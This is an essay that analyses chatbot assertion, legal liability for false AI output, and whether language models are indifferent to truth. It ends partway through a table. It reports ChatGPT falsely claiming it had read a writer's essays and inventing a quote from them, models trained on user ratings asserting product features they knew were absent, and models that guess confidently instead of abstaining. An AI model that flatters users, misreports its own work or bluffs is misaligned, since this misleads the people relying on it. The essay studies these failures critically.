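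The experiment is good evidence that models can recognise a difference in force, which counts against the idea that they handle every sentence as mere form. It is much weaker evidence about whether they assert anything themselves, because even the "speaker" task was about what Robin would say. A model can judge that Robin's assertion expresses a belief without having any beliefs to express, just as a person can know the rules of chess without playing. The mismatch doesn't show that models can't assert, either, since people also follow conversational rules they would apply inconsistently in a questionnaire.

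A more direct test would use sentences about the chatbot itself. If a chatbot answered "Madrid is the capital of Spain, though as a language model I have no beliefs", most readers would probably find it fussy but not absurd. They would take the first half as information about Spain and the rest as a remark about software. "Madrid is the capital of Spain, but that may well be false" would be much stranger, because the second half takes back the information. If readers do react this way, they treat a chatbot's answers as presenting something as true, but not as expressing a belief.

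## Who answers for a chatbot's statement, and why believe it?

When a station loudspeaker announces the wrong platform, passengers blame the railway company, which recorded the announcement and decided when to play it. If a chatbot isn't committed to the truth of its answers, perhaps nobody is, or perhaps the commitment belongs to the company that offers the chatbot, the people who wrote its training text, or the user who repeats an answer.

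### The company

A *proxy assertion* is an assertion that a person or company makes through a machine, as a railway company does through its loudspeaker. Several philosophers think a chatbot's statements are proxy assertions, but they disagree about whose assertions they are. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Philip Nickel, who holds that if anyone is responsible, it is a person or company. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel attribute the assertions to the engineers who designed the system.

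A Canadian tribunal reached a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline had to take reasonable care that its whole website was accurate, and that customers needn't check one part against another. He awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian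 dollars, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

The ruling carries limited weight. The tribunal handles small claims and can't bind other courts. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot's answer was also about the airline's own refunds, so the airline could have honored it by paying. OpenAI couldn't do the same if ChatGPT said that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

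Proxy assertion is harder to defend when nobody at the company knows what the output contains. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a museum opens on Mondays and tells another that it doesn't. If both answers are the company's assertions, the company has contradicted itself even though none of its staff has thought about the museum. But people can commit themselves to things they haven't read. Someone who signs a blank cheque may have to pay whatever amount another person fills in. A company could likewise commit itself to a chatbot's answers in advance if it does something comparable to signing.

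Air Canada arguably did so by putting a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. By contrast, OpenAI's terms of service, as the American think tank AEI notes, tell users to evaluate the output for accuracy and not to treat it as "a sole source of truth or factual information".

### The authors of the training text

Perhaps the many people who wrote down "Madrid is the capital of Spain" are vouching for it when a chatbot repeats it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is a *social technology*, a means of organising relations between people, and is more like a library, a market or a bureaucracy than an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. According to the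 Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, researchers with access to the model and its training text can sometimes trace an output to particular authors.

This explains why a chatbot's answer can be informative, but it doesn't make those authors answerable for it. Farrell and colleagues compare models with market prices, which summarise what many buyers and sellers know. Such a summary can exist without anyone having asserted it. A model can also combine true statements into a false one. Suppose one web page correctly reports that a publisher called Hart sells magazine subscriptions, and another correctly reports that a firm called Harte tricks people into subscribing. A model that confuses the two companies may produce the sentence "Hart tricks people into subscribing", which neither author claimed.

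A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), decided a case much like this. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "fraud scheme", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's model wrote a summary, called an AI Overview, that appeared above the results. It began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for disreputable practices, listed its supposed tricks, and gave advice to victims. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business. That warning didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publisher to that business.

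The court held that the summary was Google's own statement because its wording and structure were new, some of its claims appeared in none of the sources, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. If Google weren't directly liable, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, since the people who wrote the linked pages hadn't made the false claims.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered that a false statement isn't acceptable just because readers could discover that it is false, and that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This is a good reply to any company that advertises quick answers and then relies on users' caution when the answers are wrong.

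The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling isn't final, and Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a Frankfurt court had already accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for an incorrect AI Overview, but it found that the overview in that case wasn't false when read in full.

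### The user

Someone who repeats a chatbot's answer as fact makes an assertion of her own. The sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case with the invented Varghese citation, rest on this principle. Peter LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT, but he had signed the filing. Judge Castel wrote that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, but court rules make them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He found that LoDuca and Steven Schwartz had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. He fined them and ordered them to write to each judge the filing had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

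Later courts have kept the principle and sometimes imposed harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers from citing invented cases. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

People who sign a court document clearly take responsibility for it, but most chatbot users don't sign or repeat what they read. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had seen claims through Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices and that it had settled. No such lawsuit existed. The customers had acted on a false claim, but they hadn't asserted it to anyone. Wolf River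 sued Google and is seeking more than $100 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

### Nobody

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court held nobody liable for a false statement by ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included the false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the group's money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl learned within about an hour and a half that the claim was untrue, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled against him without a trial.

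One ground was that the output hadn't communicated a fact. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably take a statement to describe "actual facts", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't open the link he gave it. Cason also held that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless. If releasing a program that sometimes makes mistakes were enough to make its developer liable, no amount of care could protect the developer. Finally, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

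In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman says he thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He also points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there will be no point in bringing them. Walters had objected to letting disclaimers defeat such claims. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …"

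Some philosophers think that nobody could properly answer for many chatbot statements, even when there is a strong legal case. They call this a *responsibility gap*, where people would normally hold someone responsible but nobody is a suitable candidate. An early example, from Andreas Matthias, is a lift that learns from traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings in ways that nobody could predict or control.

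*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that speech produces a special kind of responsibility gap, because a person who asserts something answers mainly to the listener, rather than to society at large as someone who causes a car crash does. Its example is "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary home assistant that keeps learning after it is sold and tells its owner that the sun is shining when it isn't. Amazon would have to answer for a defective device or for racist remarks, but this device isn't defective, since it came with a notice that it would make mistakes while it learned. Nobody at Amazon chose the sentence or could have predicted it. The owner has a complaint about a false statement, but only the device made that statement, and a device can't owe her anything.

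Because of this gap, the paper argues that we must either widen the notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots speak. It favors widening the notion, on the grounds that people would otherwise have no words for what chatbots do.

That seems too pessimistic about the words available. People already say that a thermometer reads 20 degrees or that a timetable lists a train at nine, without supposing that either has made a statement to them. Extending responsibility to chatbots also creates a practical problem. A chatbot can't refund a fare, and if it could bear responsibility, Air Canada's "remarkable submission" that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would start to look reasonable.

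The gap is also narrower than the paper suggests. An employer often has to answer for a clerk's mistakes without having chosen or predicted the clerk's words. Most current chatbots don't adjust their weights during a conversation, and their developers train them, test them and decide when to replace them. Still, the owner who got wet because of Alexa 2.0 probably has nobody to blame, and an automatic apology wouldn't change that. This hardly matters for small mistakes, and a court or legislature can make someone answerable for serious ones, even if nobody was before.

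### What the company knew

American defamation law makes this difficult because it often depends on someone's state of mind. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the people responsible for publishing the statement, as Judge Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). But usually nobody at the company has seen a chatbot's statement before the user reads it. The Munich court didn't face this problem because German law let it order Google to stop without proof of fault, so it only had to decide whose statement the summary was.

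A complaint can change what the company knows. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false claims that he had been convicted of assault and had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He alleges that Google's legal department received two letters from him before the first of these statements. In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the letters might have reached people who could have stopped the false statements but did nothing.

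The ruling concerns what Starbuck may try to prove. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't decide that question. She left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later because she had no evidence of which users had seen them. She also didn't follow *Walters*, because that court had ruled on evidence about a particular reader and because Delaware law doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement.

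One of Starbuck's arguments uses the chatbot's own statements as evidence. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while calling the rest false. Adams wouldn't rule the theory out before the parties had exchanged evidence, "sensational as that theory may be". In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) also singles out this theory as the striking feature of the case.

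The chatbot's admission is poor evidence that the figure or the bias is real. A language model has no record of what it has told other users unless someone supplies one, and it can produce a precise figure as easily as a page number in an invented citation. Google's logs and emails could show whether either is real.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot had also falsely linked him to the attack on the Capitol. They settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the claim, and Starbuck then advised Meta on bias in AI. In another suit against Google, a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's claim go ahead in September 2026. Keene, an author whose story became a television series, filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence and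 cited Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He has not yet proved these allegations in court.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Defamation law protects reputations, so nobody can sue for defamation if a chatbot tells ten thousand students that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), use the term *careless speech* for output like this, which sounds plausible and confident but contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each instance may do little harm, but they argue that the errors add up and can damage science, education and the shared truths on which democracies depend.

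"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties of truth in European law, which apply to particular sectors or professions. It proposes a new duty for companies that provide language models, including general-purpose ones. These companies would have to bring their models' output closer to the truth through open, democratic processes, instead of deciding privately what counts as true.

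One objection is that a government with the power to enforce truth could use that power against statements it dislikes. A democratic process does not fully answer this objection, since a majority can also be wrong. The duty would be safer if it governed procedure. A regulator could require a company to measure its error rates, show its sources and correct mistakes that users report, without ruling on each disputed claim itself.

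The duty also couldn't require every answer to be true, because no developer can guarantee that. A company penalized for every false sentence might make its chatbot refuse even slightly difficult questions. Cason's distinction in *Walters* between making a mistake and failing to take care is useful here. A duty of care could also count needless refusals as failures.

Even if the duty were well designed, the company would owe it to the public or a regulator, whereas the clerk owes a true answer to the traveller in front of him. A student who failed a test because of a chatbot's wrong answer might see the company fined but get nothing herself.

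### Believing something that nobody vouches for

A traveller who asks a clerk when the last train leaves usually just believes the answer. On the *assurance view* of testimony, which Richard Moran defended in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), she is entitled to believe it because the clerk vouches for it. By telling her, he takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives her a reason to believe it that she wouldn't get from merely observing him.

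On the *reliability view*, a person may believe an answer because statements from its source are usually true. Jennifer Lackey defends a version of this view in *Learning from Words* (2008). In one of her examples, a teacher rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because she thinks that is her job. Her pupils still learn about evolution from her.

Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times in 100 but doesn't vouch for its answers. On the assurance view, a user can still believe it, but she has to treat its answer as she would an instrument's reading, so she needs evidence that the chatbot works well on her kind of question. If the answer is wrong, no speaker has let her down, and if a friend asks how she knows, she can't refer him to anyone who has to defend the claim.

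On the reliability view, a chatbot that is right 95 times in 100 deserves as much belief as a clerk who is right equally often, and more than a clerk who vouches for everything he says but is right 80 times in 100. This seems correct as a guide to what to believe. Someone who overhears a clerk answer a traveller has about as much reason to believe the answer as the traveller does, although the clerk gave an assurance only to the traveller.

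But vouching can help a listener tell which statements are more likely to be wrong. A clerk who expects to answer for his mistakes has a reason to add "but check the board" when he isn't sure. The traveller can then rely more on the clerk's unqualified statements than on his statements as a whole. If a chatbot words its 95 right answers and its five wrong ones with equal confidence, the user can't tell from the wording which ones to doubt.

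The average can also mislead her about her own question. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions are about well-known matters, and the chatbot gets 79 of them right. The other 20 are about small firms and obscure court cases, and it gets 16 right. It is still right 95 times in all, but a user who asks about a small firm should expect a wrong answer one time in five. Long answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

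To tell which answers are likely to be wrong, the user needs a sign that appears with a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the sign appears with 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones, an answer with the sign has about a 30% chance of being wrong (40 out of 135), and one without it has about a 1% chance (10 out of 865). A disclaimer that appears under all 1,000 answers leaves each one with a 5% chance of being wrong.

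A better test is whether the linked page contains the claim, which it did not in the Munich case, or whether the answer stays the same when the user asks again in a new conversation. An independent record, such as a court's own database, is better still. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a weak test, as Schwartz discovered.

To spot an exception, a reader also needs some reason to look for one. Riehl was on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and had doubts about the claim from the start. Wolf River's customers had less reason to look, because they were searching for a company they didn't know well, and such a search might turn up a lawsuit over sales practices.

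## Is a language model indifferent to truth?

Even if nobody answers for a chatbot's statements, the program that produces them might still favour true ones, just as the writer of an unsigned note about the last train may have checked the time carefully. Several philosophers think the program doesn't favour true statements. They call its output *bullshit*, which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made into a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

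### Liars and bullshitters

Suppose a man at a station tells a traveller that the last train leaves at nine. If he believes it leaves at eight and wants her to miss it, he is lying, and he has to keep track of the truth to mislead her. If he has no idea when it leaves, but says nine because it sounds about right and he wants to seem knowledgeable, Frankfurt would call that bullshit, even if the train does leave at nine.

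Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguishes the liar from the bullshitter by what each hides. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides his wish that the listener believe something false, while the bullshitter hides that his intention is "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". The bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing, even if he doesn't mislead anyone about the facts.

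Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who says on a visit to a town that its people make it so wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is true, or even whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Frankfurt considered bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because a liar at least pays attention to the truth.

### The essays ChatGPT had not opened

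Stone and Stojnić examine in detail a conversation in which ChatGPT praised Amanda Guinzburg's essays without having retrieved them. It looks like a clear case of indifference to truth. Guinzburg wanted to choose essays to send to a literary agent, and asked how ChatGPT would know which were strongest. ChatGPT said it would read them as an editor or agent would. When she sent a link to the first essay, ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" of "unflinching emotional clarity".

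Guinzburg later asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her work, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that her description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it, but she hadn't written that phrase. When she objected, ChatGPT gave what it called "a full, honest response", claiming that it could usually read posts on the website Medium but had failed to retrieve an essay from another site, Substack, when it hadn't read the Medium posts either.

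Stone and Stojnić point out that a word like "stunning" normally expresses the speaker's judgment, which requires having read the essay. ChatGPT's praise didn't depend on the essay, and the reply would presumably have been much the same if the link had led to a different text.

The exchange fits Frankfurt's description unusually well, because the main falsehood was about what ChatGPT was doing. But Frankfurt was describing people, and on his account the praise was bullshit only if ChatGPT intended to pass itself off as a reader. If it had no intentions, it was neither bullshitting nor lying.

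### The argument that ChatGPT is a bullshitter

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), adapt Frankfurt's idea so that it can apply to a program without a mind. They divide bullshit into two kinds. *Soft bullshit* requires only a lack of concern for truth. *Hard bullshit* also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs as follows:

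1. If a speaker is indifferent to whether an utterance is true, the utterance is bullshit.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they match its design, and its makers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text, not to convey truths.
5. So ChatGPT doesn't intend to convey truths.
6. So it is indifferent to whether its output is true, and its output is at least soft bullshit.

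Hicks and his co-authors agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, even though a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either. They argue that ChatGPT differs from a rock because it produces text that looks like statements, and because its makers designed that text to convince people.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more cautious about hard bullshit. It argues that ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and that this function arose through a process much like selective breeding. If such a function counts as an intention, then ChatGPT intends to seem like someone with beliefs and aims, and so misleads its users about what it is doing. The paper acknowledges that this depends on controversial views about the mind. Either way, a person can use ChatGPT to bullshit, like a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate.

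If their argument is right, ChatGPT's praise for Guinzburg's essays was soft bullshit and perhaps hard bullshit. But so would be "Madrid is the capital of Spain", since the argument applies to everything ChatGPT produces.

Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5. "Indifferent to truth" can mean that a system doesn't aim to be truthful, or that its output doesn't depend on what is true. A thermometer is indifferent only in the first sense, because it doesn't intend to convey the temperature but its reading still depends on it. Step 5 supports only the claim about aims, while the worry about chatbots is mostly about the second sense. ChatGPT's praise for the essays didn't depend on the essays, but its answer "Madrid" does depend, through the training text, on which city is the capital of Spain.

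Hicks and his co-authors also doubted that connecting chatbots to databases would make them much more accurate. They thought the extra text would only make the chatbots' answers more convincing. This was too pessimistic, since retrieval is now a standard way to reduce hallucinations.

### Whether a model could care

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) object that calling a chatbot a bullshitter treats it too much like a person. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, their point is that a human bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true but is capable of caring. Whether a language model can care about anything is highly contentious, as Haugeland's remark about computers not giving a damn suggests. Hicks and his co-authors can reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, and a system can lack that concern even if it is incapable of having it.

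Fisher thinks this reply leaves a problem, because a bullshitter has to *say* something. If saying something requires intentions, a model without them isn't a bullshitter, just as wind in the trees isn't one when it happens to sound like "shhh".

Fisher therefore proposes a definition of bullshit that mentions neither speakers nor attitudes. On her view, a language model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a truth-evaluable statement without first assessing whether the statement is true. Models can do this but don't have to. Her evidence is two answers ChatGPT gave her in 2023 to the same question, about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. The October answer was a cheerful story in which Major lost his footing, photographers captured the scene, and he emerged soaked and smiling. The November answer was that there was no record of any such incident.

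Two answers to one question are weak evidence that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, since answers can vary by chance. A model could also learn to reject odd questions without assessing anything. But Fisher's definition works well for ChatGPT's answer when Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading her essays. She was asking for a fact, and nothing in the exchange suggests that ChatGPT checked before it answered yes. "Stunning" is harder to classify because it is a judgment of taste, although it falsely implies that ChatGPT had read the essay.

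### Whether training rewards truth or the appearance of it

Gunkel and Coghlan also object that developers train many models to give correct answers, and that these models seem to track the truth. If so, calling them wholly indifferent to truth is misleading.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, replies that human raters reward the *appearance* of reliability. They tend to prefer confident, complete answers and to mark down "I don't know". In DeVilling's example, a user asked a chatbot with no access to a clock for the time in Tokyo. It answered 3:47 p.m. and apologised only when the user pointed out that it couldn't know. On this account, the indifference is in the reward, so it doesn't matter whether the model has attitudes. ChatGPT's praise for Guinzburg's essays would be bullshit because training had favoured replies that please.

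But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that none of the signals used in this training encode truth. Training rewards truth where a rater or an automatic check can recognise it, and elsewhere it rewards whatever looks true. A rater who read ChatGPT's praise without opening the link could not have known that the praise was unrelated to the essay.

DeVilling also shows that a model can track its own uncertainty accurately without conveying it to users. It might be right in 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%, and still word every one of those answers as "The answer is X".

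### Judging the output instead

Gunkel and Coghlan propose applying the word "bullshit" to bad output, regardless of what produced it. Wyatt illustrates the advantage with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude writes a referee's report on a draft paper and identifies real flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the report helpful, but by the argument of Hicks and his co-authors, both are bullshit.

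This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Frankfurt's bullshitter can also say true and helpful things by luck. But the report on the draft identified real flaws because the model had processed the draft, not by luck, whereas the praise for Guinzburg's essays came from a model that hadn't retrieved them. An account that can't distinguish these cases doesn't much help someone decide what to rely on.

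Wyatt builds on a definition by Florian Cova, who counts a statement as bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked into it would find the contribution much less interesting. Cova argues that bullshit can therefore be truthful. For example, a tourist in Nice points at a dish on a menu, and the waiter tells him that it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The dish turns out to be sardines in oil. The name does describe the contents in a way, and an experienced diner might guess them.

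Wyatt simplifies this. He calls a statement bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not, regardless of the speaker's attitudes. A model trained only on recent medical articles, and trained always to answer, would probably produce bullshit if asked when Sally Hemings was born, while a model with good sources on early American history probably wouldn't.

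The praise for Guinzburg's essays is bullshit under both definitions. She was trying to decide which essays to send, and praise that didn't depend on the essays couldn't help her. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" isn't bullshit under either definition if the user wanted to know the capital.

Wyatt's definition is too broad, though. If a careful clerk gives a traveller the wrong time because of a misprint in the timetable, his answer doesn't further her aims, but it would be unfair to call it bullshit. Cova's version avoids this problem if the traveller couldn't easily have discovered the misprint. But neither definition distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake or from a statement made without concern for truth. A user who gets one bad answer needs to know how the model produced it, as well as what it says, to judge whether to expect more.

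### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference by comparing what a model outputs with what it "believes". For each statement, they estimate a belief $p$ between 0 and 1, using the probability that the model gives to an answer when they put the matter as a multiple-choice question. They then record its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if its output affirms the statement and 0 if its output denies it. The Bullshit Index is

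$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the output affirms, $\mu_0$ is the average belief in those it denies, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements affirmed. The number $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them.

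Imagine three speakers who have the same beliefs about two capitals but make different claims:

| Statement | Belief | Honest speaker | Liar | Indifferent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | 0.9 | affirms | denies | affirms |
| Barcelona is the capital of Spain | 0.1 | denies | affirms | denies |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.9 | affirms | denies | denies |
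| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.1 | denies | affirms | affirms |

The beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.4. Each speaker affirms half of the statements, so the square root is 0.5. The honest speaker's average belief is 0.9 in the statements he affirms and 0.1 in those he denies. This gives $r = (0.8/0.4) \times 0.5 = 1$ and an index of 0. For the liar the averages are reversed, so $r = -1$ and the index is also 0. The indifferent speaker's average belief is 0.5 in both groups, so $r = 0$ and the index is 1.

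The index therefore captures Frankfurt's distinction. The liar gets every answer wrong and the indifferent speaker gets half right, but only the liar's claims depend on what he believes is true. A listener who knew he was lying could learn both capitals by reversing everything he said. The sign of $r$ separates the liar from the honest speaker. Someone who believed that Sydney was the capital, and said so, would also get a low index, because the index compares claims with beliefs and not with the facts.

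The formula can miss flattery. If a speaker agrees with all four statements, the formula has no denied statements to average and gives no value, even though agreeing with everything is a clear case of not caring what is true. The word "belief" also claims too much, since the researchers are comparing a model's answers to two kinds of question.

### What training on ratings did

Liang and colleagues used the index to study a simulated online shop, where a customer asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or left it unknown. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b's output stated that the product had the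 feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts rather than confused about them. The figures support this, though they don't show complete indifference. After training, the model was still about 30 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when the product had it than when it didn't, down from about 76 points before training.

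The researchers also counted four kinds of bullshit. *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no substance, such as praise for a red car's "style, charm, and adventure". *Weasel words* avoid a firm statement, such as saying that a product "may" help "in some cases". *Paltering* misleads with true statements, such as citing a fund's strong past returns but omitting its high risks. *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence. All four became more common after training. The harm that paltering did to shoppers by leading them to bad purchases also nearly doubled.

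These counts are weaker evidence than the table, because another language model did the labelling and people hardly agree about what belongs in each category. In the researchers' own study, agreement among human judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false claims about products don't have this problem, since the researchers had decided what was true. But the training rewarded only pleasing the customer, so the result shows what that kind of reward can do, and other developers' training may not have the same effect.

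Another test gave GPT-4o an index of 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952, which would make them almost completely indifferent to truth. That test used only cases where the assistant had bad news to disclose. If the right answer is nearly always the same, there is little variation to correlate, and even an honest model could score close to 1. The correlations printed beside the scores are also ten times too large to match them.

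Researchers can't apply the index to a single conversation like Guinzburg's. They would need many conversations, including some in which ChatGPT had opened the essays, to see whether its claims to have read them varied with its "belief" that it had. Under the four-part scheme, ChatGPT's praise looks like empty rhetoric, and its statement that it was reading every word was an unverified claim.

### Newer models

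Ethan Mollick, whom Fisher quotes, wrote that ChatGPT in 2022 would make up a whole set of facts when asked how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation. BullshitBench tests for this weakness with 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Before late 2025, models accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's models then began to challenge more than 70% of them, and later more than 90%, while other companies' models lagged behind. According to petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly challenged only 34 of the 100 questions in May 2026 and partly challenged another 39.

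Arena, which tested over 80 models, concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that this ability is not a by-product of larger models or longer reasoning. That supports Fisher's view that language models can bullshit but don't have to. The benchmark uses three language models as judges. It would be more convincing if it also included questions that sound absurd but aren't, since a model could score well by challenging anything unusual.

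In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three newer models to play a truth-teller, a liar and a bullshitter. Each model answered 210 four-option questions many times. As truth-tellers, the models were right at least 99.9% of the time. As liars, they were wrong 96% to 98% of the time, whereas random answers would have been wrong only 75% of the time. They could hardly have avoided the right answer so consistently without identifying it.

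A speaker who ignored the truth would be right about 25% of the time. When told to ignore it, Gemma 4 was right 11.9% of the time, Qwen 3.5 41.2% and GPT-OSS 76.1%. Gemma behaved rather like a liar and GPT-OSS rather like a truth-teller. All three models generated the least reasoning when they told the truth, and GPT-OSS used about twice as much for each of the other two roles. The researchers had expected the bullshitter role to need the least, because a bullshitter doesn't have to work out what is true.

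These models were following instructions to play a part, so the results don't show how much their ordinary answers depend on the truth. For a case like Guinzburg's, a better test would be to send a chatbot a good essay, a bad one and a broken link, and see whether the praise changes.

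## What in training and inside the model favours true statements?

A station clerk who doesn't care about travellers may still give them correct times if the railway docks her pay for each mistake. Similarly, a language model's answers could come to depend on the facts because of how developers score them, whether or not the model can care about anything. How well this works depends on what the scoring rewards.

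### Why guessing pays

Pretraining leaves a model unreliable about facts that appear only once in its training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. The model could avoid a false statement by answering "I don't know", but often it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

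They trace such guesses to how developers test models, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. But if a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining is better.

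In general, if an answer has a probability $c$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the average score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\lambda$$

This is above zero only if $c > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, answering is worthwhile if there is any chance of being right. That chance must be above 50% with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

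Suppose two models both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. When they don't know an answer, one guesses and the other abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
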